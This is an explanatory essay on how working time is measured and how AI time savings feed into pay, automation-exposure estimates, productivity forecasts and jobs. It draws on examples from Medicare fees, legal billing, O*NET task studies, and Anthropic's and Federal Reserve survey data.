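Doctors' organisations strongly opposed the efficiency adjustment. It affects more than 7,000 services, or 95% of those that doctors provide, according to AMA figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment*. The best evidence against it is a 2025 analysis of 1.7 million operations by Christopher Childers and colleagues in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons*. They found that operations took about 3% longer in 2023 than in 2019. The college that publishes the journal opposed the adjustment, but the times come from hospital records rather than surgeons' estimates.

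In a statement quoted by Open Minds in *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, CMS pointed to long-standing complaints that Medicare overpays for certain procedures and underpays for time-intensive care such as family medicine. A uniform cut is a crude remedy because it takes the same 2.5% from a scan that software now helps to read in half the time as from an operation that has become slower.

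### Reasonable hours in court

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but civil rights laws and many others let a court order the losing side to pay a reasonable fee for the winner's lawyers. The Supreme Court explained how to calculate this fee in Hensley v. Eckerhart (1983). The judge multiplies the hours the lawyers reasonably spent on the case by a reasonable hourly rate, leaving out hours that were "excessive, redundant, or otherwise unnecessary". The judge can then reduce the result if the client won only part of the case.

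The case concerned patients at a state hospital in Missouri who had sued over their treatment and living conditions. Their lawyers claimed 2,985 hours at $40 to $65 an hour, about $150,000. The trial judge removed 30% of one lawyer's hours because he was inexperienced and had not recorded his time as he worked, and awarded $133,332.25. The Supreme Court sent the award back because the judge had not properly considered how much the patients had won.

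Unlike Medicare, American courts have no table of official times. The lawyers report how long they took, the other side objects, and the judge then decides how much of that time was reasonable. In Fox v. Vice (2011), the Supreme Court said the goal is "to do rough justice, not to achieve auditing perfection", so judges may estimate instead of examining every entry, and they often cut a whole bill by a percentage.

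Suppose a lawyer with a reasonable rate of $300 an hour spends 20 hours on a brief. If the judge accepts all 20 hours, the losing side owes $6,000. With AI, the brief takes her 10 hours and the losing side owes $3,000, so the gain goes to her opponent. She could ask for a higher rate because she works faster, but courts base rates on what similar lawyers in the area charge, so this helps her only once those lawyers' rates have risen.

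If a lawyer avoids AI and claims 20 hours, the losing side can argue that 10 of them were unnecessary. A Canadian judge accepted a similar argument in 2018 in Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc., an injury case. He reduced the costs that the losing side had to pay and remarked that AI would have significantly shortened the lawyers' preparation. The remark has no authority in American courts, but they could reason the same way under Hensley's test.

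In February 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected a law firm's attempt to use answers from ChatGPT to support its hourly rates.

### Billing clients for work done with AI

Private clients often pay by the hour too, so a lawyer who halves her hours on a task halves her income from it. The American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' organisation, advised in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she actually spent. In its example, a lawyer takes 15 minutes to enter information into an AI tool that drafts a court document. She may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends checking the draft. She generally cannot bill a client for learning to use a tool she will also use for other clients.

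A contract that used to take a lawyer four hours at $400 an hour cost the client $1,600. If she now spends 15 minutes giving instructions and an hour and 45 minutes checking the result, she can bill $800. The client gets the whole saving, and the next invoice shows two hours instead of four.

Several state bars, whose rules bind lawyers, agree that a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time she actually spends. North Carolina's opinion, from November 2024, deals with a lawyer who needs one hour for a task that used to take three. She can't bill for three hours, but she can offer a flat fee instead if the client agrees and the fee is not clearly excessive. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2025-205 sets the same limit on hourly billing.

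The ABA warned that if AI makes a task much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. Virginia's state bar disagreed in Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 (2025). Time is only one of several factors that make a fee reasonable, along with the difficulty of the work, the lawyer's skill and the result, so in the Virginia bar's view a lawyer does not have to lower her price just because AI has made her more efficient.

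Virginia's position makes sense when a client knows what a contract usually costs and can get other quotes. The client agreed to pay $1,600 for a sound contract and gets one. Virginia's position also gives the lawyer a reason to adopt better tools, which hourly billing takes away. The ABA's warning is more useful for clients who rarely hire a lawyer and can't tell that a $1,600 document now takes 20 minutes. They can't compare lawyers well enough for competition to bring the price down, so an ethics rule may be the only thing that does.

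### Who supplies the time

Each of these systems depends on information from people with a stake in the result.

| System | Who supplies the time | Who gains from a long time | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory time study | The worker, by her pace, and the observer who rates it | Workers | Managers, sometimes with a union |
| UK fair piece rate | The employer, who runs the test | Workers | HMRC and the courts |
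| Medicare work units | Doctors who perform the service | The same doctors | An AMA committee, then CMS |
| Court-awarded fees | The winning side's lawyers | The same lawyers | The losing side, then the judge |

Taylor knew that workers deliberately held back so that employers would not learn how fast a job could go. He thought careful timing would stop this. The sociologist Donald Roy saw workers still holding back when he was a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he described how operators on piecework kept their earnings to about $1.25 an hour even when they could easily have earned more, because they expected managers to retime any job that paid too well and cut its price. When a job paid badly, they slowed down and took the guaranteed hourly wage.

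So the shop's output records didn't show how fast the men could work. Workers who discover that AI halves the time a task takes have the same reason to keep quiet, so an employer who relies on the times they report may be slow to find out. Researchers who time people for AI tests also have to consider incentives, although their participants don't usually have a piece rate to protect.

Another problem with Medicare's surveys is that few doctors answer them. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the typical response rate was about 2%. The doctors who reply know that reporting a longer time can raise their own fees, so one would expect the official times to be too long.

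In *Accuracy of Valuations of Surgical Procedures in the Medicare Fee Schedule* (2019), David Chan, Johnny Huynh and David Studdert compared the committee's times for 293 procedures with recorded operating times. The committee's times were off by about a fifth on average, with some too long and others too short. Orthopaedic surgeons and urologists gained from the errors, while heart surgeons and neurosurgeons lost. Self-interest may explain some of the errors, but not why some specialties reported times that lost them money.

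CMS has started to question the AMA committee's role in setting doctors' pay, and asked for comments on it in its proposed rule for 2027, according to the AAFP's *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). Hospital records could replace many of the survey answers for surgery, since hospitals already note when an operation begins and ends. They would help much less in timing a doctor who reads test results between patients, because nobody records when she starts.

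## How automation forecasts turn tasks into shares of working hours

Medicare has official times for several thousand services, but nobody has timed most of what other people do at work. Economists who want to know how much of that work AI could do start from written descriptions of jobs. They use these to estimate a percentage of jobs, tasks or hours, and readers often treat the three as the same number.

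### From a list of tasks to a percentage

An analyst first lists the tasks in an occupation, usually from O\*NET. She judges whether AI could do each task or speed it up by a set amount. Then she gives every task a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are time shares, she gets a share of working hours:

exposed share = sum over all tasks of (time share × exposure)

A task's exposure is 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails, though some analysts use a fraction for cases in between. Suppose an office worker has five tasks, and AI could halve the time she spends on three of them. It could also halve the time for a fourth, writing a report, but only with software that connects the AI to her company's data, so the analyst scores that task 0.5.

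| Task | Hours per week | Time share | Exposure | Time share × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting customers | 18 | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| Processing invoices | 10 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Writing the report | 6 | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Scheduling | 4 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Filing | 2 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Total | 40 | 100% | | 47.5% |

If the analyst counts tasks equally, the exposed share is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. This is higher than the 47.5% share of hours because meeting customers is only one task of five but fills almost half the week. An equal count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If O\*NET listed paper filing and electronic filing separately, the exposed share would rise to 75% under equal counting, while the share of hours would not change.

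The exposed share of her hours also depends on the half credit for the report. It would be 40% with no credit and 55% with full credit.

None of these figures measures the time she would save. If AI exactly halves the time she spends on invoices, scheduling and filing, those 16 hours shrink to eight. She then saves a fifth of her 40-hour week, although 40% of it is exposed.

### Jobs, tasks and hours

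Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University judged whole occupations in *The Future of Employment* (2013), the study that made this kind of forecast famous. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on O\*NET data to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

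This method gives everyone in an occupation the same risk rating, even if their tasks differ. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) instead used surveys in which workers described their own tasks, and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Many people in occupations rated high-risk also did work that machines of the time could not do, such as dealing with customers. Both estimates concern technology that is now more than a decade old, but the gap between them helps explain why later researchers mostly judged tasks rather than whole occupations.

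In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes at the same quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 sorted O\*NET's 19,265 tasks into those with no exposure, those exposed to the language model alone, and those exposed only if the model had additional software or could process images.

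They found that the language model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks by this much. With software built on top of it, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The 19% is the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed, so it doesn't measure how much work is exposed. It includes everyone in an occupation with 51% of its tasks exposed, but nobody in one with 49%. It also counts tasks that need additional software as half exposed. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone. When Eloundou and colleagues fully counted tasks that need additional software or other kinds of AI, this share rose to 49%.

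*Who Counts as Exposed?* shows that the choice between half credit and no credit for tasks that need more software can reverse a comparison between two studies. For the paper, seven AI models rated 18,796 tasks again, imagining a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. The paper counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study when tasks that need more software got half credit, but more when they got none.

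They argue that the right amount of credit can't be determined from data. That is true for a single all-purpose index, but someone with a particular decision to make can often choose an amount. A company deciding what to buy this month should give no credit for software that doesn't exist yet, while a ministry planning training for the next decade should probably give it a lot.

Records of what people do with AI can help check these judgements. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes an index of the O\*NET tasks that people use Claude for. In the data used for *Who Counts as Exposed?*, only 7.6% of tasks showed any use. But a task may show no use because AI can't help with it, because few people have tried, or because they use another company's product. Anthropic also sets a task's value to zero if the 2023 ratings classed it as unexposed, so the index can't be used to find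 tasks that those ratings wrongly ruled out.

In *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute report, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of current US working hours, 44% with agents and 13% with robots. To reach this main result, they divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, decided what abilities each activity requires, and compared these with the abilities machines had demonstrated.

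They use "agents" to mean any machine that does nonphysical work, including ordinary software. Nonphysical work accounts for 65% of US working hours and physical work for the other 35%. By their estimate, agents could therefore do about two thirds of the nonphysical work, and robots over a third of the physical work.

The 57% comes from the more cautious of two scenarios, and the other gives 65%. Yee and colleagues present the 57% as technical potential, not a forecast of job losses, and note that adoption may take decades. They count abilities that machines have shown only in a laboratory, so some of these hours may be far too expensive to automate today.

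McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they believe the potential is large. The institute states that McKinsey's partners pay for its research and that nobody commissions it. The estimate could also be too low by now, since it is based on the technology of 2025 and assumes that machines cannot do most work that needs social and emotional skills.

| Study | What it judges | Test | Main result |
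|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Occupations | Could machines do the job? | 47% of US jobs at high risk |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Could AI halve the time at equal quality? | 47–56% of tasks, with added software |
| Yee and colleagues | Activities, weighted by hours | Have machines shown the required abilities? | 57% of US working hours |

The three results are close only by coincidence. AI could halve the time a task takes without being able to do it alone. If half of a worker's tasks are exposed, she may spend much more or much less than half her week on those tasks.

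### Estimating how long tasks take

Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O\*NET classes them as core or supplemental to an occupation, not by how long they take. Core tasks got a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks got 0.5. A task is core if at least 67% of workers consider it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as important, though they surely spend much more time cutting hair.

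To replace such weights with time shares, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated how the working day divides between tasks in 876 occupations.

The researchers took the frequencies from O\*NET, where workers chose one of seven answers for how often they do each task, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". They converted these answers into times per day, counting "hourly or more" as seven, "several times daily" as two, "daily" as one and rarer answers as fractions, and then averaged the results for each task.

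O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so they first asked a language model, but its answers often added up to more hours than people work. They then asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which task takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks in an occupation. They threw out ties and answers that the model gave with less than 70% probability, and used the rest to rank the tasks by duration.

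A ranking puts tasks in order but doesn't give their length in minutes. To get minutes, the researchers used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values of several unknowns within fixed limits. They set two main limits:

- All durations multiplied by their frequencies must add up to seven hours a day.
- Each task must take longer than the next one in the ranking by at least a fixed margin.

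Many sets of durations may fit these limits. The program chooses the set with the largest gap between the longest and shortest task, because the researchers assume that this gap is large in most jobs.

Suppose an assistant answers messages seven times a day, attends two meetings and drafts one document. The ranking puts the document first and messages last. In hours, the daily limit is:

(7 × message) + (2 × meeting) + (1 × document) = 7

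With a margin of 30 minutes, the program gives a message no time, a meeting 30 minutes and the document the remaining six hours. But 30 minutes per message, an hour per meeting and 90 minutes for the document would also fit. With a margin of 90 minutes, the document must take between 3.1 and 4 hours. With a margin of two hours, no set of times fits, because even if messages took no time, two two-hour meetings and a four-hour document would add up to eight hours.

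When no solution met all the limits, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped the ranking's limits, starting with the shortest task, until the program found one. They had to do this for 64% of the occupations.

### What changes when tasks count by time

They then compared exposure under the core and supplemental weights with exposure under their time shares. They used an updated version of the 2023 test and counted a task as exposed if AI could save more than half the time it takes.

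| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

AI could help a massage therapist plan treatments, keep records and refer clients to colleagues, but these tasks take up little of her day. Forest workers spend most of their time cutting down trees, running bulldozers and maintaining campsites, and little of it on the tallies and equipment checks that AI could speed up.

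Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have many tasks that involve other people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies. But in the estimates, these tasks take up about a tenth of their time. They spend most of the rest analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which AI could speed up.

Weighting tasks by working time lowers the estimated exposure of most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones. It also moves 11 occupations out of the 25 most exposed. Nine of those 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers and travel agents. The 11 new entries include statisticians, economists, computer programmers and creative writers.

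Newspapers and government reports have published lists of the most exposed jobs, and policymakers may use them to decide who needs help. But losing a place in the top 25 is weak evidence that a job is safer. Telemarketers' exposure fell only from 90% to 86%. Four of the 11 occupations dropped out even though their exposure rose, because others rose more. Bookkeeping clerks are among those four, so it would be a mistake to cut their retraining because of the new list.

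### How far to trust the time shares

To test the ranking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited workers online from five occupations: human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. In each occupation, 10 or 11 people passed the checks on attention and understanding. These workers compared pairs of tasks from their own job, and the researchers combined the answers into one ranking per occupation.

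The rank correlation between the workers' ranking and the estimated one ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Ignoring ties, 0.50 means that two rankings agree on the order of three pairs out of four, and 0.66 means about five out of six. Guessing would get half right. The result for customer service representatives, the lowest of the five groups, narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimates agreed with each group's ranking about as well as a typical member of the group did.

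That is decent evidence that a language model can tell which of two office tasks takes longer. But nobody checked the estimated hours against recorded hours, so it isn't evidence that actuaries spend 89% of their time on exposed tasks. All five occupations involve mostly office work, and they don't include massage therapists, forest workers or actuaries.

The researchers also tested how much the time shares could change within the remaining limits. For each occupation, they found the solution most different from their own, and by their measure the difference averaged 1.5 hours in a seven-hour day. They also tried a different goal, spreading time as evenly as the limits allow, and the exposure results hardly changed. This suggests that the choice of goal matters little, but it gives less reassurance about the limits. In the assistant's case, a larger margin narrowed the range for the document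 from several hours to less than one without any new information about her day.

Converting frequencies into daily counts may cause a more serious error. "Hourly or more" counts as seven times a day, so a call-centre worker who answers 60 calls a day is counted as answering seven. The program also tends to give short tasks as little time as the margin allows. Together, these two problems could greatly understate the hours people spend on short tasks that they repeat all day. Clerical and customer service jobs contain many such tasks, so part of their fall in the ranking may come from the method.

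Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2025) asked a language model directly for time shares. Their estimates have a rank correlation of 0.55 with those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. This is only weak support for the second set, since both rely on language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose their 70% cut-off partly because it gave the best match with Anthropic's estimates of task time.

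Researchers don't yet agree on how to estimate time shares. *Who Counts as Exposed?* derives its shares from O\*NET's answers on frequency and relevance, without estimating how long a task takes. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked tasks by frequency alone, the order was almost unrelated to the tasks' estimated time shares. Two studies from the same year can both be presented as weighting tasks by time and still give the most weight to different tasks.

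Work diaries would be a better source. The American Time Use Survey already records how people spent their day, but its categories are too broad to separate one work task from another. Until somebody collects such data, the large changes are more believable than the exact figures. For example, massage therapists almost certainly spend most of their time massaging people, whether the exposed share is 16% or 25%.

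### A forecast made in hours

Exposure estimates usually have no date attached, so they are hard to prove wrong. The World Economic Forum has made forecasts that are easier to check. It surveys employers about how work is divided between people and machines now and how they expect this to change.

In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), companies in 12 industries estimated that people did 71% of task hours and machines 29%. They expected the machine share to rise to 42% by 2022. The forecast for 2025 was 52%, according to the Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018). The Forum announced it in a press release titled *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), whose title describes a share of hours as a number of tasks.

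Two years later, in *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, the Forum repeated its forecast that people and machines would spend equal time on existing tasks by 2025. It first reported that automation was clearly behind this forecast in *The Future of Jobs Report 2023*, where employers put the machine share at 34%, one point higher than in 2020.

| Edition | Machine share at the time | Forecast machine share |
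|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

The machine share rose by five percentage points between the 2018 and 2023 editions, whereas employers had expected it to rise by 13 points by 2022. In 2023 they forecast a share of 42% by 2027, the same share they had earlier forecast for 2022. They also pushed back their forecasts for particular kinds of work. In 2018 they expected machines to do 62% of information and data processing by 2022, and in 2023 they expected 65% by 2027.

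These figures are managers' estimates, and nobody timed the work. According to a copy of the World Economic Forum report, the 2023 survey asked what proportion of the time spent on a task could not be automated and was therefore left to the company's human workforce. Few managers can know this for a whole company. Different companies may also have answered each time, so a change of one percentage point means little. A gap of eight percentage points between forecast and estimate is harder to attribute to these weaknesses, especially as the Forum concluded that automation had been slower than employers expected.

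The failed forecast shows that employers overestimated how fast they would adopt automation. McKinsey's 57% concerns what machines could do, not what companies have bought, so the failed forecast isn't evidence against it. The forecast is also weak evidence about the adoption of today's AI, because employers answered the 2023 survey within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

The Forum changed its categories in *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, published in January of that year, so the forecast for 2025 cannot be tested exactly. Employers now estimated that people working alone did 47% of tasks, machines did 22%, and people and machines together did 30%. They expected a nearly even three-way split by 2030.

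The new category is useful because the time a person spends drafting a report with AI is hard to classify as either human or machine work. But whether the 2018 forecast was right now depends on how one counts shared work. If half of it counts as machine work, the machine share is 37%, not far above the 34% of 2023. The share reaches the forecast 52% only if all shared work counts as machine work.

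## From hours saved to output and jobs

We could forecast exactly how many hours of work machines can take over and still not know how much output will rise or how many people will lose their jobs. Some hours of work cost more than others, and an hour that AI saves can lead to extra output, other work, free time or a dismissal.

In the firm from the first section, assistants work 600 hours at $20 an hour and engineers work 400 hours at $45. If AI could speed up everything the assistants do and nothing the engineers do, 60% of the firm's hours would be exposed, but only 40% of its payroll. If wages are half of the firm's costs, the exposed work makes up 20% of costs. It is even harder to infer the effect on jobs from hours. If AI saves everyone 10% of their time, a firm of 100 people might manage with 90, but a firm of three would save less than one full job.

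### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

To get from savings on single tasks to the output of a country, economists usually start from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes:

productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of total costs × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 10% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources, which is a gain in total factor productivity. Each task's saving can be weighted by its share of costs because, in a competitive economy, firms spend money on a task only as long as it is worth the price.

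The best-known application to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. He reached his estimate in several steps.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI, weighted by its economic value | about 20% |
| Part of that work that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Affected share of the economy (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
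| Saving in labour costs on the affected tasks | 27% |
| Saving in total costs, since labour is little more than half of them | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | about 0.7% |

That is the total for a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Other economists dispute most of the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu applied it to language models because he had no better figure. The 27% is an average from early experiments with call-centre staff and writers. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a median estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* examines the contrast between the two estimates.

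*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the 27% with 175%, assuming that models keep improving, and arrives at about 20% over a decade. Faster work explains only part of the difference, because 175% of 4.6% is only 8%. The rest must come from a larger share of affected tasks. Someone who works 175% faster needs 64% less time, so entering 175% in the formula as a cost saving gives far too high a result.

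Acemoglu thought the experiments overstated AI's benefits because they tested easy-to-learn tasks. In his April 2024 draft, allowing for harder tasks lowered the estimate from 0.71% to 0.55%, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). A revised version of that paper cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt them. In a July 2026 essay, translated in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he still expected AI to be able to fully replace less than 5% of work within ten years.

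The 27% now looks like the most outdated of his inputs, since it is based on chatbots that drafted text or suggested replies. The share of work that firms will find worth automating is much harder to judge, and the estimate depends on it just as much.

### The hours that AI doesn't speed up

Hulten's theorem works for small changes, and a technology that sped up most working hours would not be a small change. In that case it helps to count the hours that remain. Suppose AI makes a share s of all hours k times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours on average, so output per hour grows by a factor of:

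1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is McKinsey's 57% of US working hours, a 40-hour week contains 22.8 hours of work that AI could speed up and 17.2 that it couldn't. If AI doubles the speed of the first part, those 22.8 hours shrink to 11.4 and the week's work takes 28.6 hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1.4. If that part took no time, 17.2 hours would remain and output per hour would rise by a factor of 2.3.

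| Share of hours sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | In no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 57% | 1.40 | 2.05 | 2.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.0 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show how little speeding up one part of a computer can speed up the whole. Speeding up 57% of the work without limit raises output less than half as much as speeding up 90% of it tenfold.

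The formula rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that AI is free and that checking its work takes no extra time. People must be able to move from the faster tasks to the remaining ones, and somebody must want the additional output. Every unit of output must also need the same tasks in the same proportions as before. A home inspector who writes her reports in half the time still has to drive to each house, so driving time limits how many more inspections she can do. If her clients would accept a longer report and fewer visits, she could do more writing and less driving, and driving time would limit her output less.

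Economists who study such bottlenecks add that the slow work takes up a growing share of the total as other work speeds up. In the 57% example, the work that AI can't speed up fills 43% of the week at first, 60% once the rest goes twice as fast, and 88% once it goes ten times as fast. William Baumol described this in the 1960s for the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many hours to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in industries that became more productive, so concerts become more expensive relative to other goods.

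Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the idea into a model of growth, and wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains that automation may raise growth only for a time if the tasks people still have to do become bottlenecks.

The main reply is that the share of work AI can do won't stay fixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Charles Jones's 2025 argument, that hard steps in research will limit how much AI speeds up new ideas, with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The table is consistent with both. Any given share implies a ceiling, but the ceiling rises from 2.3 to 10 when the share goes from 57% to 90%, so it depends heavily on whether AI can do the last few tasks.

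### Time savings estimated from conversations

Acemoglu took his estimates of savings from a handful of experiments, whereas Tamkin and McCrory drew theirs from everyday use. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), they sampled 100,000 conversations from the Claude.ai website. They had Claude estimate how many hours each task would take a competent professional without AI, given the right skills, tools and background information. Claude also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read, think and type.

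By these estimates, the average task would have taken a professional 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. At the extreme, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum work that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours.

Tamkin and McCrory first tested whether the wording of the question affected Claude's answers. It had little effect, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Their better test compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times. The developers knew the projects well, but their own estimates reached only 0.50. Claude tended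 to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

That is a respectable result, but it covers only the time tasks take without AI, and only for one kind of work. Nobody timed how long people spent on tasks with AI. Claude was instructed to include reviewing time in its estimates, but a transcript can't show what a user does after leaving the chat. If an 84-minute task takes 17 minutes with AI, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking the result, the saving falls to 44%. Anthropic acknowledges the omission and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. People also choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, and presumably bring those it does well.

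Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem to extend the result to the whole economy. They weighted the saving on each task by the task's share of working time and the occupation's share of all wages, and counted tasks that didn't appear in their sample as unchanged. They assumed that the entire US economy would adopt the AI models of late 2025 within ten years and that the models would not improve. Labour productivity would then grow by an extra 1.8% a year, and total factor productivity by 1.1%, more than fifteen times Acemoglu's figure. Claude also estimated the time shares, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that Anthropic checked these estimates only for consistency with each other.

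The estimated gain in output also depends on how the savings are added up. Suppose 11% of all work goes five times as fast, which is what an 80% saving means. Anthropic's logarithmic method gives about 19% more output, close to its own total for ten years, while the remaining-hours formula gives only 10%. The higher figure is right if people keep spending 11% of their time on the faster tasks and can make good use of five times as many reports and programs. If they need reports only in proportion to everything else they do, the lower figure is right. Tamkin and McCrory mention bottlenecks as a possible constraint on growth but subtract nothing for them.

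In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues later accounted for Claude sometimes failing at a task. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*.

### Time savings that workers report

In a quarterly survey of American adults, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as having saved no time. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, AI saved 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

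FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in that quarter, 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week, and that it assisted 6.3% of all working hours. Out of every 100 hours worked, people used AI in 6.3 and saved 2.2, so the same tasks would have taken 8.5 hours without AI. That is a saving of 26%, which is roughly comparable to Anthropic's figure of 80% in what it measures. Part of the gap probably comes from the time workers spend around the conversation, which they notice but which isn't in the transcript.

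The growth in hours saved since 2024 seems to come from more people using AI, with each user saving about as much as before. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that users saved 5.4% of their hours in late 2024. Dividing the 2.2% of hours saved in mid-2026 by the 39.2% of workers who use AI gives 5.6%, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

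But the survey could miss large savings. The highest answer is "more than 4" additional hours, so a programmer whose AI agents saved her 20 hours ticks the same box as a colleague who saved five. Savings were already larger in computer and mathematical occupations, at 3.8% of hours in the second quarter of 2025, according to FRED, compared with 1.8% for all workers. People may also overestimate or underestimate how long work would have taken without a tool they use every day.

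Adoption is a more visible limit. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Exposure scores explain only some of the differences in use. Anthropic's calculation assumes universal adoption rather than 39%, which explains part of the difference between its result and the survey's.

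St. Louis Fed researchers estimated that a 1.6% saving in hours in early 2025 meant 1.3% higher labour productivity, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. Such estimates depend on what people do with the saved time. Some assume that people use all of it productively, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

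### Where saved hours go

Suppose a translation agency employs ten people who translate 500 pages a week at $40 a page. AI cuts the time per page by 20%, so each translator can now do 62.5 pages instead of 50. If competition forces the agency to pass on the saving, the price falls to $32. The number of translators it needs then depends on how many more pages customers order at that price.

| Pages ordered per week | Translators needed |
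|---|---|
| 500 | 8 |
| 625 | 10 |
| 750 | 12 |

The number of jobs stays the same only if orders grow by 25%, as much as output per hour. Customers who have always wanted more translations than they could afford may order 750 pages. If customers translate only what the law requires, they will still order 500 pages, and two translators will lose their jobs.

An agency with little competition can keep its price at $40 and sell the same 500 pages. It could dismiss two people and keep their wages as profit. It could also keep all ten and give them other duties, or let them work 32 hours for full pay. The outcome depends on who has the power to decide, and the time saved is the same in every case.

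The effect of lower prices on demand can change over a product's life. The economist James Bessen showed in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that employment in American cotton, steel and car making grew for decades while output per worker rose quickly, and only later declined. Cloth was so expensive at first that lower prices brought in many new buyers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further savings of labour mainly reduced employment. Nobody knows yet whether lower prices for software or legal advice in 2026 would increase demand a lot, as they did for cloth in 1830, or only a little, as in 1950.

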